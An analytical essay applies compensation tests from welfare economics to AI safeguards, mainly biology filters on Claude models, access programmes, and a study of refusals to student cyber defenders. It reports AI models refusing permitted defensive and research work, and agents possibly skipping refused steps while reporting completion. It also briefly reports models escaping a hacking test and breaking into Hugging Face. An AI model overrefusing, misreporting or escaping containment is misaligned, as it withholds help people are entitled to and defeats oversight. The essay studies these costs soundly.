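# When making AI systems safer leaves identifiable groups worse off

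## What it means for a safety measure to leave someone worse off

A biologist who asks an AI model how a virus enters human cells may get no answer, because the model's developer has added a filter to keep such information from people who want to build weapons. The filter may well make the world safer, but the biologist loses an afternoon, or a line of research, and gains only the same small share of extra safety as everyone else.

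AI companies and governments now use many such measures. Companies block certain questions, hold back new models, or sell them only to customers whose identity they have checked. Legislatures bar children from some products and put legal duties on developers. The harms these measures are meant to prevent could affect a great many people, as a deliberately started epidemic would, but the measures often burden a small, identifiable group.

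A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Allan Feldman observes that such a change would win unanimous support. That explains most of its appeal, since nobody has to decide whose interests count for more.

Safety measures rarely qualify. Suppose a filter lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in 200,000. Over a very long run, that saves five lives a year on average, but in almost any given year it saves nobody. The people it protects are statistical people, because even if the filter does one day prevent the disaster, no one will be able to list those who would have died. The biologists it blocks are identifiable. Their employers know them, and the company's records show which of their questions the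 filter stopped. Their loss is also certain, while the public gains a slightly better chance of avoiding the disaster.

This doesn't show that the biologists' loss matters more, since saving five lives on average still counts as saving five lives. But the two sides look very different to anyone choosing between them, because the people who lose can write letters describing what happened to them, while the people who gain don't know who they are. The biologists also belong to the public that the filter protects. If the danger were large enough, each of them might gain more in safety than she lost in access, and the filter would be a Pareto improvement. That is unlikely here because the filter reduces the risk so little.

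### Putting a price on a gain and a loss

When a measure helps some people and harms others, someone has to weigh the gains against the losses, and there is no agreed unit of well-being for doing so. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that all work on different principles. Economists mostly use money, which at least has the same units for everybody, in one of two ways.

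Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something good or stop something bad. Willingness to accept is the least they would take in exchange for going without the good thing or putting up with the bad one. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* gives the example of an orange whose price falls from six cents to four. A buyer's willingness to pay is the most she would pay for a licence to buy at the new price, and her willingness to accept is the least she would take to keep paying six cents.

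For an orange, the most a person would pay to keep it and the least they would accept to give it up will be nearly the same. The two figures can differ when the stakes are large compared with the person's income. A young researcher on a modest salary might be unable to pay more than $10,000 a year to keep a tool that her work depends on, but her salary doesn't limit what she would demand for giving it up. People also seem to ask more for what they already have than they would pay to acquire it, which some economists attribute to psychology rather than income. Either way, the same loss can look small or large depending on whether the researcher is asked what she would pay or what she would accept.

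### The Kaldor test and the Hicks test

The compensation tests came out of a dispute about whether economists could recommend anything. HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of the subject, recounts how Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that science offers no way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Roy Harrod replied in 1938 that, if so, economists could not even defend the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain. Repeal in 1846 had helped everyone who bought bread but hurt the landlords who grew the wheat, so, like almost every policy, it was not a Pareto improvement.

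Nicholas Kaldor answered in 1939 with what became the Kaldor test, which a change passes if those who gain could pay those who lose enough to accept it and still be better off. On this view, the bread buyers gained enough from repeal to have compensated the landlords and still come out ahead. Kaldor thought that whether anyone should actually pay the landlords was a political question on which an economist had no special authority.

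The Hicks test reverses who would pay whom. A change passes if those who would lose could not afford to pay those who would gain to give it up. The name has stuck, although John Hicks's 1939 article endorses Kaldor's test and contains no version in which the losers pay. HET Website credits that version to Hicks's work of 1939 and 1940 together.

An invented example shows the difference. Ten million people each value the protection of a biology filter at $5 a year, or $50 million in total. The filter costs 2,000 biologists $10,000 a year each, or $20 million in total. Assume for now that this is both the most they would pay to stop the filter and the least they would accept to live with it. The gainers could compensate the biologists in full and keep $30 million, so the filter passes the Kaldor test.

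The Kaldor test fails if the biologists would instead accept the filter only for $30,000 each, because the public's $50 million would no longer cover the $60 million in compensation. The biologists still could not raise more than $10,000 each, or $20 million in total, to prevent the filter. The Hicks test also depends on what the public would take to go without it. If each person would want at least the $5 she would have paid for the filter, the biologists would need at least $50 million to prevent it. They could not raise that much, so the Hicks test passes.

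| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Public would pay to have the filter | $50m | $50m |
| Biologists would accept to live with it | $20m | $60m |
| Kaldor test | passes | fails |
| Biologists could pay to stop it | $20m | $20m |
| Public would accept to go without it | at least $50m | at least $50m |
| Hicks test | passes | passes |

The filter blocks the same questions and prevents the same disasters in both columns. The tests disagree in the second column because the Kaldor test uses the losers' willingness to accept, which here is three times the willingness to pay that the Hicks test uses.

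Lozada (2021) sets out the algebra behind this. In a simplified notation, write v(s, m) for how well off a person is in situation s with income m. The compensating variation, CV, is the sum that, taken away after the change, would leave her exactly where she started:

v(new, m − CV) = v(old, m)

The equivalent variation, EV, is the sum that, given to her instead of the change, would do her as much good as the change:

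v(old, m + EV) = v(new, m)

For someone who gains from a change, CV is the most she would pay to have it, and EV is the least she would accept to go without it. For someone who loses, both figures are negative. Her CV is minus the least she would accept to put up with the change, and her EV is minus the most she would pay to avoid it. In their usual form, the Kaldor test checks whether everyone's CVs sum to more than zero, and the Hicks test does the same with EVs. The second version of the filter fails the Kaldor test, because the CVs sum to 50 − 60, or −$10 million, but passes the Hicks test, because the EVs sum to at least 50 − 20, or $30 million.

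Neither test requires anyone to pay anything. In the first version, a levy of $2.50 on each of the ten million members of the public would raise $25 million. Each biologist would receive $12,500 against a loss of $10,000, and each member of the public would keep $2.50 worth of her gain, so the filter would be an actual Pareto improvement. Without the levy, the filter still passes the Kaldor test, but each biologist is $10,000 a year poorer.

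Hicks was uneasy about this, even while recommending the method. He wrote that reformers had usually pushed their changes through without compensating anyone, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think compensation was always owed, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with some way of making good the losses, and to count the side effects of paying for them. For example, if the levy cost $4 a head to collect, the total would be $40 million, more than the $30 million by which the public's gain exceeds the biologists' loss.

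Pareto himself seems to have been stricter than the economists who built on his work. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) reread an 1894 article and found Pareto arguing that compensation should count in making policy only if someone carries it out. Others had taken the article to argue the opposite, reading it as an early statement of the compensation tests.

In practice, compensation often goes unpaid, including when the change is a safety rule. Just, Hueth and Schmitz, in *The welfare economics of public policy*, give the example of bans on DDT and other pesticides. In many cases the bans cost producers revenue, and the producers were not compensated. The central objection to both tests is that compensation people never receive cannot justify their losses. Defenders of the tests have replies, including the hope that people who lose from one change will gain from later ones.

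### When a change and its reversal both pass

The Kaldor test also has a more technical problem, which Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. It can approve a change and then approve undoing it. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* discusses a two-person illustration that the legal philosopher Jules Coleman used in 1980. A variant of it uses only two goods, bread and cheese.

Ann has four loaves and Ben has two cheeses. Both like variety, so each would rather have two of one food and one of the other than four of a single kind. A new policy leaves Ann with two loaves and Ben with four cheeses, so Ben gains and Ann loses. The policy passes the Kaldor test because Ben could compensate Ann and still be better off than before. If he gave her one cheese, she would have two loaves and a cheese, which she prefers to her original four loaves, and he would have three cheeses, one more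 than he started with.

Suppose the change goes through and Ben hands over nothing, as the test allows. Someone then proposes reversing it, which would take Ann from two loaves to four and Ben from four cheeses to two. The reversal also passes the test, because Ann could give Ben one loaf. Ben would then have two cheeses and a loaf, which he prefers to four cheeses, and Ann would have three loaves instead of two.

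Trading first would have solved the problem for Ann and Ben, but trade does not remove it in general. In Scitovsky's example, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes it, the two people start in each situation from a division of the goods that no further trade could improve for both, and the reversal still happens. This is because the test compares one particular division of the old goods with every possible division of the new ones. Testing the reverse change compares one particular division of the new goods with every possible division of the old ones.

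Scitovsky called the outcome absurd and proposed a double test. A change counts as an improvement only if it passes the Kaldor test and reversing it fails that test. This is equivalent to passing both the Kaldor and Hicks tests, because the losers from a change are the people who would gain from reversing it, and the reversal fails if they can't compensate the gainers for giving it up. The first version of the biology filter passes the double test, and the second fails it. William Gorman pointed out a flaw in the double test in 1955. With three options, it can rank the first above the second and the second above the third without ranking the first above the third.

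Reversals are probably not a major concern when judging a small AI filter. They come from changes in the relative prices of goods or from large shifts in who owns what, and a filter that affects 2,000 biologists would change neither much. A policy that altered the pace of AI development across a whole economy could change both substantially. Economists have not fully settled when reversals can happen in practice. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* argued that they should not arise for normal goods, which people buy more of as they get richer, so long as the change does not expand some production possibilities while shrinking others. A published correction, *Scitovsky Reversals in Benefit-Cost Analysis with Normal Goods*, withdrew part of that claim and showed a reversal with only normal goods.

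In 1950, Ian Little raised a different kind of objection to compensation tests. A change can pass such a test by making the rich so much richer that they could more than make up the losses of the poor, even if they keep the money. Little doubted that many people in England would agree that such a change had made the community wealthier. He added a second requirement, that the resulting distribution must also be satisfactory, and acknowledged that this involves a value judgment.

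Little's criterion requires us to consider who bears the loss from the filter, which the totals don't show. A loss of $20 million might fall on 2,000 well-funded laboratories at drug companies, or on 2,000 doctoral students who have no other way to get the help. The totals and the results of both tests would be the same in either case. Someone using Little's criterion could accept the filter if the laboratories bear the loss and reject it if the students do, or accept it in both cases provided the students get something in return.

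### Worse off than what?

All of this assumes that everyone knows what the biologist's position would have been without the filter. That position is the baseline for judging whether someone is better or worse off, and with AI models people often disagree about what it is.

The biologist would get help worth roughly $5,000 a year from a filtered model, mostly for writing and data analysis, and roughly $15,000 a year from an unfiltered one. With no new model, she would get nothing. The filtered model therefore leaves her about $10,000 a year worse off than unrestricted release would, but about $5,000 a year better off than no release. Whether the filter leaves her worse off depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with.

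The filter's effect on the public also depends on the baseline. People outside the laboratory are better off than under unrestricted release, because fewer dangerous answers get out. But they may be worse off than under no release, since a filtered model that lets even a few dangerous answers through adds a small new risk. So a company that compares its filtered model with no release can accurately say that the model benefits biologists, and a biologist who compares it with unrestricted release can just as accurately say that the filter harms her.

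Choosing the baseline is partly a question of fact. If the company would have kept the model back without the filter, "no release" is the relevant comparison. If a competitor was about to sell a similar model with no filter, the comparison changes. Outsiders can look for evidence on both points, such as whether the company has held back other models or what its competitors did in the same months, but the company knows its own intentions best and has a reason to present them favorably. A third baseline is what people had before the change. If an older model answered a researcher's questions and its replacement blocks them, she has lost something she had, and showing this doesn't require knowing what the company might otherwise have done.

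The other part is a question of rights. The article *Welfare Economics* restricts the compensation principle to cases where the law is neutral between the two sides, and gives the example of a small airline that flies over a wealthy neighbourhood. If everyone has a right to peace and quiet, the law stops the flights without anyone working out what the residents would have paid to end them. AI filters raise the same issue. If the public has a right not to bear the extra risk, the biologists are asking for an exception, and it is natural to ask what they would pay for it. If researchers have a claim to the tools of their trade, it is natural to ask what they would accept to give them up. In the second version of the example, these amounts were $20 million and $60 million, respectively.

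In that version, installing the filter fails the Kaldor test, but so does removing it once it is there, because the biologists' $20 million can't compensate the public for losing it. The test therefore favours whatever is already in place. The Pareto standard favours the status quo even more strongly because, as Just and colleagues say, almost any change will hurt someone. Whoever describes the starting point therefore goes a long way towards deciding the result.

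A company might answer that its customers knew the rules could change. Hicks considered a similar argument, that people who lose from a change should have allowed for the risk. He saw some merit in it, since an economy works better when people plan ahead, but thought that if it were always decisive, the case for many other useful reforms would be weaker. The argument fits a firm with lawyers that built a product on a model whose terms of service allow new restrictions, but it is less convincing for a student who had never heard of the filter until it blocked her.

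### How the safeguards reach a user

The baseline also depends on the kind of safeguard, because each kind takes away something different.

A release delay holds back the whole model. The company has finished or nearly finished training it, but spends extra weeks or months on tests and protections before selling it, sometimes giving a few selected customers early access. People lose the time they would have had with the model. Those who lose out this way are the hardest to identify, because no record exists of the questions they would have asked, and because the company may never have promised the earlier date they are comparing against.

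A refusal comes from the model itself, which developers have trained to decline certain requests, usually by rewarding examples in which it declines and explains why. The user can see the refusal and can rephrase the question or ask it elsewhere. The boundary between requests the model accepts and those it refuses is imprecise, so two people who want the same harmless information may get different results because one of them happened to use an alarming word.

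A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put one on biology questions to Claude Fable 5. Classifiers have trouble with biology because much of it is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm. A vaccine designer and someone planning an attack may need the same fact about a virus. A harmless request blocked as dangerous is a false positive, and even an accurate classifier produces many of these when real attacks are rare. Suppose that ten requests in a million are dangerous, and that the classifier catches nearly all of them but also blocks one harmless request in a hundred. It will stop about ten dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers can make the classifier less strict, but it will then miss more of the dangerous requests. They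 can also offer trusted access, which means looser safeguards, or a restricted model, for users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

A company can soften a block with a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user's loss is the difference between that model's answer and the one the stronger model would have given. There may be no difference on a routine question, but the weaker model may get a hard one wrong. If the company has not told the user about the switch, she may trust the wrong answer because she thinks it came from the model she paid for.

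## Biologists blocked from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and blocked almost all biology questions on it from the first day. The model belonged to Anthropic's most powerful class, Mythos, which only selected partners could use until then. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model, then Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also offered the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5. According to HLTH (2026), only selected biology researchers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of computer networks, could use that version.

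The block was more galling because Anthropic was advertising the model as a tool for biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported the company's statements that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and had produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, imitated the model's replies by writing, "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Neyshabur was also objecting to limits on AI research, which Anthropic had at first planned to hide from users.

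The blocks extended to questions that looked nothing like weapons research. The news site Silicon Canals reported that the question "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said that the classifier was firing at the start of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even when the only input was the word "Hello". The system may still have been working as designed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and search results. A disease modeller's project folder presumably contains a lot of material about pathogens, and Claude Code may have loaded some of it along with the greeting.

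Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had handled 95% of cases without switching models. But that average includes programmers and lawyers who never ask about biology. If one request in 50 were about biology, Anthropic could block every one of them, including almost every request from a virologist, and still report 98%.

The essayist Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, was more worried about the long run. AI might speed up the discovery of new therapies for decades, and Cremieux feared that safeguards like these would slow that progress and lead to harsh regulation of existing biotechnology. If every future model had the same safeguards, people would also lose help with their own health problems and undergraduate coursework. Anthropic's changes in August addressed much of the worry about health and coursework, but they did little for professional biologists, so the worry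 about therapies and regulation remains.

### How the classifier draws its line

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company decides what to block. Its staff write a set of rules, called the classifier's constitution, about which content to block and which to allow. They then prepare training data that follows the rules and train the classifier on it. Most real requests won't exactly match any training example, so the classifier has to classify them by resemblance. The rules therefore set the boundary only indirectly. For instance, if the examples of harmless requests included no blood tests, the classifier might block a patient's question about her lab results because it resembles a question about a toxin.

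Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It intends its classifier to block the first two and some of the third, which it calls a safety margin. It gives "an abundance of caution" as the reason, and some margin does seem hard to avoid. Classifiers make mistakes, so a line drawn exactly at the edge of the dual-use group would let through every dangerous request whose risk the classifier slightly underestimated. Anthropic also says that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so they would try to write requests that fall just outside the line. A classifier that is worse at telling similar requests apart needs a wider margin.

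At launch, the margin covered nearly all harmless biology. Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe exempt harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. It then checked that the classifier still flagged harmful and dual-use requests. The new version went live on 6 August, eight weeks after launch, and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Press reports such as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* took that figure from the company.

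The people who gained most were patients trying to understand symptoms or lab results, students, and doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Little had changed by November, when the company released Fable 5.2. In its help article, Anthropic still tells users to expect a large fraction of dual-use biology requests to fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, and recommends against using the Fable models for professional biology.

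Anthropic defines a false positive as a case in which the classifier fires on content outside its scope, and that scope includes dual-use biology. When a vaccine designer asks a harmless virology question and it is sent to Opus 5, this therefore counts as a correct block. Anthropic can truthfully report a low false positive rate for biology while turning away most of the virologists who use the model.

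The definition also affects what people pay. Anthropic bills users for requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model has produced any output. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it charges only in the categories where false positives are rarest. It doesn't charge for requests that its cybersecurity classifier blocks at the same stage. The sums are presumably small, but the people who lose from the safeguard pay the company that imposed it instead of being compensated.

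### Five thousand harmless requests for each malicious one

Even without a safety margin, most blocked requests would be harmless because real attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send ten million biology requests, one in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 9,999,900 |
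| Blocked | 99 | 499,995 |
| Answered | 1 | 9,499,905 |

The classifier stops about 5,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of malicious requests that the classifier blocks, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the number of harmless requests stopped for each malicious one is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*t* × *p*)

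Catching every malicious request would barely change the ratio. Cutting *f* by 85%, from 5% to 0.75%, would lower it to about 760. But if one request in 1,000 were malicious instead of one in 100,000, the ratio would fall to about 50 with the same classifier. The ratio therefore depends heavily on *p*, which even Anthropic can only estimate, because its count leaves out attackers who disguise their requests well enough.

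There is some evidence that *p* is not zero. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report describing five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses the gaps in American law that the cases exposed. Campbell (2026) covered the same report for Engadget in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. We can't calculate a rate from these five cases, because they include only what Anthropic found and the research may have had another purpose. But the people involved were scientists, so checking credentials may not solve the problem.

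The classifier stops 5,000 harmless requests for every malicious one, but whether it is worth having also depends on how much harm the malicious requests would be expected to do. Suppose that each harmless request it stops costs someone $20 in lost time. Stopping one malicious request then costs about $100,000. If the average malicious request had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, stopping it would be worth $1 million, and the classifier would easily pass the Kaldor test. If the chance were one in 100 million, stopping it would be worth only $10,000, and the classifier would fail.

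The case for blocking biologists depends on how much Fable 5 adds to what an attacker could do without it. Anthropic says its assessments show that the model could give an attacker capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Outsiders have had little chance to check. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, examined what Anthropic had published about chemical and biological risks from a later model, Mythos 5.1. It concluded that the company's finding relied largely on subjective evidence. It also noted that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks, though it had given outside groups a version of the model to test for several other risks. The critique recommended letting the model use more computing power in the tests, or justifying the current limit. Tests with more computing power might show that the model is more capable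 than its published scores suggest, so Anthropic could be understating the risk as well as overstating it.

### Three baselines for a blocked biologist

Anthropic defends the June launch by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone until the safeguards were much better, which would have taken "weeks or months". That estimate looks fair, since the improved classifier arrived after eight weeks. (Fable 5 was also unavailable for part of June because of an unrelated suspension over export controls.) Compared with no release, the blocked biologists lost very little. They could use Fable 5 to write code or draft a grant application, and their biology questions went to a model they already had. Everyone else got the new model up to eight weeks sooner, along with whatever small risk it added.

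This is a good argument for the safety margin, which Anthropic mostly needed time to narrow. It is a much weaker argument for the dual-use block, which was still in place five months after the launch. Even a better classifier cannot tell a vaccine designer from an attacker who sends the same words, so Anthropic would have to know who is asking. It could have started taking applications from biologists on the day of the launch. Selected researchers had Mythos 5 in June, which shows that looser access was technically possible. Vetting thousands of laboratories is slow, and Anthropic may not have been ready to do it, but it had options besides blocking all of them or delaying the model for everyone.

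Compared with what she had before June, a biologist didn't lose much either. She still had Opus 4.8, and by August she had Opus 5. The blocks are irritating, though, because a single one moves the rest of the conversation to the weaker model, and if she switches back, her original question may set off the classifier again.

Research is competitive, so a laboratory can fall behind even if its tools don't get worse. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes close research partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. It also describes Anthropic's own drug discovery programmes, some of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results that the company's researchers had obtained partly with Mythos models, and acknowledged that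 the company was blocking life science research on its most capable model. A small laboratory might lose a patent or a first publication to someone with better access who is working on the same protein, though none of this suggests that Anthropic blocks biologists to protect its own drug work.

A blocked biologist's loss is largest when compared with unrestricted release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a protein design test on which that model scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. Someone designing proteins would lose little by using Opus 5.5 without safeguards, but ordinary customers can't get that version, and Fable 5.2's biology fallback is the older Opus 5.

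On a broader test of scientific work, by contrast, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. The safeguards lowered the overall score by less than one percentage point, but a researcher whose entire project fell back to a model like Opus 5.5 might lose more than 16 points.

### Who gets trusted access

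On 27 August, 11 weeks after the launch, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, which it was setting up with the US government. By the time it released Mythos 5.2 in November, researchers could apply through what it now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. Those accepted can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens (word fragments), compared with $10 for Fable 5 at its launch, so vetted users don't pay more for access. By default, they must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may worry a company with an unpatented molecule. Anthropic lets some customers in its cybersecurity programme keep an existing exemption from this rule for now, but mentions no exemption for biologists.

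Anthropic invites "life sciences researchers" to apply, but describes those with access as "vetted organizations". A student or a researcher working alone will presumably need an institution to vouch for them. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme seems more open to individuals, since *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* tells any security professional whose work is blocked to apply.

Also on 27 August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 one-year subscriptions, free or at $15 a month. Leaders of research groups at academic or nonprofit institutions qualify and can add their group's members. Biologists and chemists are eligible, but can use only Opus-class models for work in their own fields. The offer is hard to see as compensation for the block, because a physicist who had lost nothing could get the same subscription and use Fable for her research.

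OpenAI has a similar problem and a more complicated set of programmes. It acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme gives select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking anything associated with weapons. Only institutions that already have a service agreement can apply, and they must request an application from their account representative.

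OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations that are not yet customers, but the terms are demanding. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to act for their organisation and that the research fits its mission. On the form, the organisation confirms that it has controls against misuse by its own staff, such as background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim. OpenAI can end the access at any time without a refund. If the danger includes working scientists, as Anthropic's five cases suggest, controls like these make sense. A university or a drug company probably has most of them in place, but a start-up with two employees would struggle to monitor its own staff.

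OpenAI requires a separate application for its strongest biology models, the GPT-Rosalind family. OpenAI's *Request access* calls the research preview a limited release and warns that some applicants may have to wait. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The lower tier, Discovery, covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The higher tier, Research, requires a further review, and only some of the organisations that pass get the newest model. Companies apply under a business agreement. Laboratories at American universities can apply for free seats through an academic plan, but a laboratory in Nairobi or Warsaw would need its institution to buy an agreement first. One exception is OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which sponsors defensive projects such as disease surveillance and welcomes academic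 applicants.

At both companies, the biologists most likely to get full access work at large institutions with legal departments and compliance staff, and they could also have managed most easily without it. A doctoral student can get access if her supervisor applies, but a retired virologist or a scientist between jobs has no obvious way to qualify. They may not even learn that Anthropic's programme exists, because the help article for people whose requests Fable 5.2 has blocked still says that details on applying for biology access will follow.

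## Security defenders refused help by AI models

A security team responding to an attack has much less time than a biologist to rephrase a blocked question or apply for an exemption. Its questions also look more suspicious. To remove a malicious program, the team has to work out what the program does and how it survives a restart, and it may ask for help in the same words as someone writing such a program. AI companies block some of these requests to keep their models from helping hackers, and this blocks some defenders too.

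### Refusals at a student competition

The most detailed figures come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which teams of students defend working computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests that the defending students wrote for AI models. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, and current ones might refuse more or less often.

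| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |

System hardening means making a system harder to break into, for example by closing unused network ports. Few security tasks are more defensive, yet it had the highest refusal rate of any task. The attack vocabulary consisted of 11 words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell".

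Models seemed to refuse more often when told that the work was allowed. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "authorized" or "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite requests to remove the justification but keep the technical content, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to distrust justifications because people who want to trick them often pose as security researchers.

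This would matter more for automated agents than for students. A student who is refused can reword the question or do the job by hand, but an agent may skip the step and report that it has finished, leaving the system exposed. Developers also tend to tell a security agent in its instructions that it has permission to do the work, and statements of that kind were associated with more refusals.

### Small numbers behind the percentages

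The comparison between requests with and without attack words is weaker than it looks, because the students wrote the two groups of requests for different purposes and nobody sent the same request in two wordings. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the groups "semantically equivalent". A student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for something riskier. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student wanted it for training, but a cautious model could reasonably decline.

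Few requests contained the words at all. If *q* is the share that did, the published rates imply that

30.5*q* + 11.2(1 − *q*) = 12.2

which makes *q* about 5%, or roughly 120 requests. The same sum for authorization statements gives about 6%. Campbell and colleagues single out requests that had both, half of which met with a refusal, as the worst case in the data. The percentages fit five refusals out of ten requests, so that result could easily be chance.

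The rewriting test comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it compares versions of the same request. But the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% is only about ten refusals. The paper's appendix also describes the method as rewriting *refused* prompts. If the researchers left the answered prompts alone, the refusal rate could only go down, and some of the drop would have happened without any rewriting, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. Resending the original prompts would have shown how much of the drop came from this variation.

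The labels are also rough. Software identified refusals by searching each answer for set phrases. One of these, "potentially malicious", would also appear in helpful advice about a suspicious file, so the count for malware analysis is probably too high. When three of the researchers judged 200 answers themselves, they found refusals in 35%, while the software found them in 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their refusal rates upper bounds.

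That may be wrong for the overall rate. A random sample from data with 12.2% refusals would not contain 50%, so the researchers presumably picked about as many flagged answers as unflagged ones. People and software agreed on 80% of the answers, so the software must then have been wrong about 35 of the 100 it flagged and missed five refusals among the other 100. The full data had about seven times as many unflagged answers as flagged ones, so the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out and leave the rate at about 12%. About a third of the answers flagged as refusals would still not be refusals.

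The researchers also tested how well different features of a request predicted a refusal, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Attack words and authorization statements together scored 0.572. A numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful material, much as Anthropic's biology classifier does. This seems plausible, but words that appear in one request out of 20 could not have predicted most refusals, however strongly the models reacted to them.

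The study shows that 2024 models refused a fair number of legitimate requests, and it makes a reasonable case that alarming language was part of the reason. It doesn't show how much a refusal hinders a defender. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result.

### The attack log at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models that had escaped from a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events from the log, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate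 real damage from decoys.

The team first tried leading models available only through their makers' servers. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours with GLM-5.2 instead of the usual days.

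Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis. The students' questions about logs probably contained little that looked like an attack, whereas Hugging Face had to submit the actual attack. The log would have been hard for anyone to read. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training institute SANS, writes that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell leftover test code from real hacking tools.

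The first disclosure did not name the models that refused, but Hugging Face named them in a longer post-mortem on 27 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, names the same two. When Fable 5 blocks a biologist's question, the less capable Opus still answers it, but switching to Opus didn't solve the problem here because Opus had its own cybersecurity safeguards.

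Neither Hugging Face in its first disclosure nor Forlini in the article says how much time the team lost. The attack ended on Monday 13 July, and the company had analysed the log and published its account by Thursday, so the refusals can't have delayed the team by more than a few days, and a few hours seems likelier. Even a few hours matter, because the company doesn't know which stolen passwords and keys it still has to cancel until someone has read the log.

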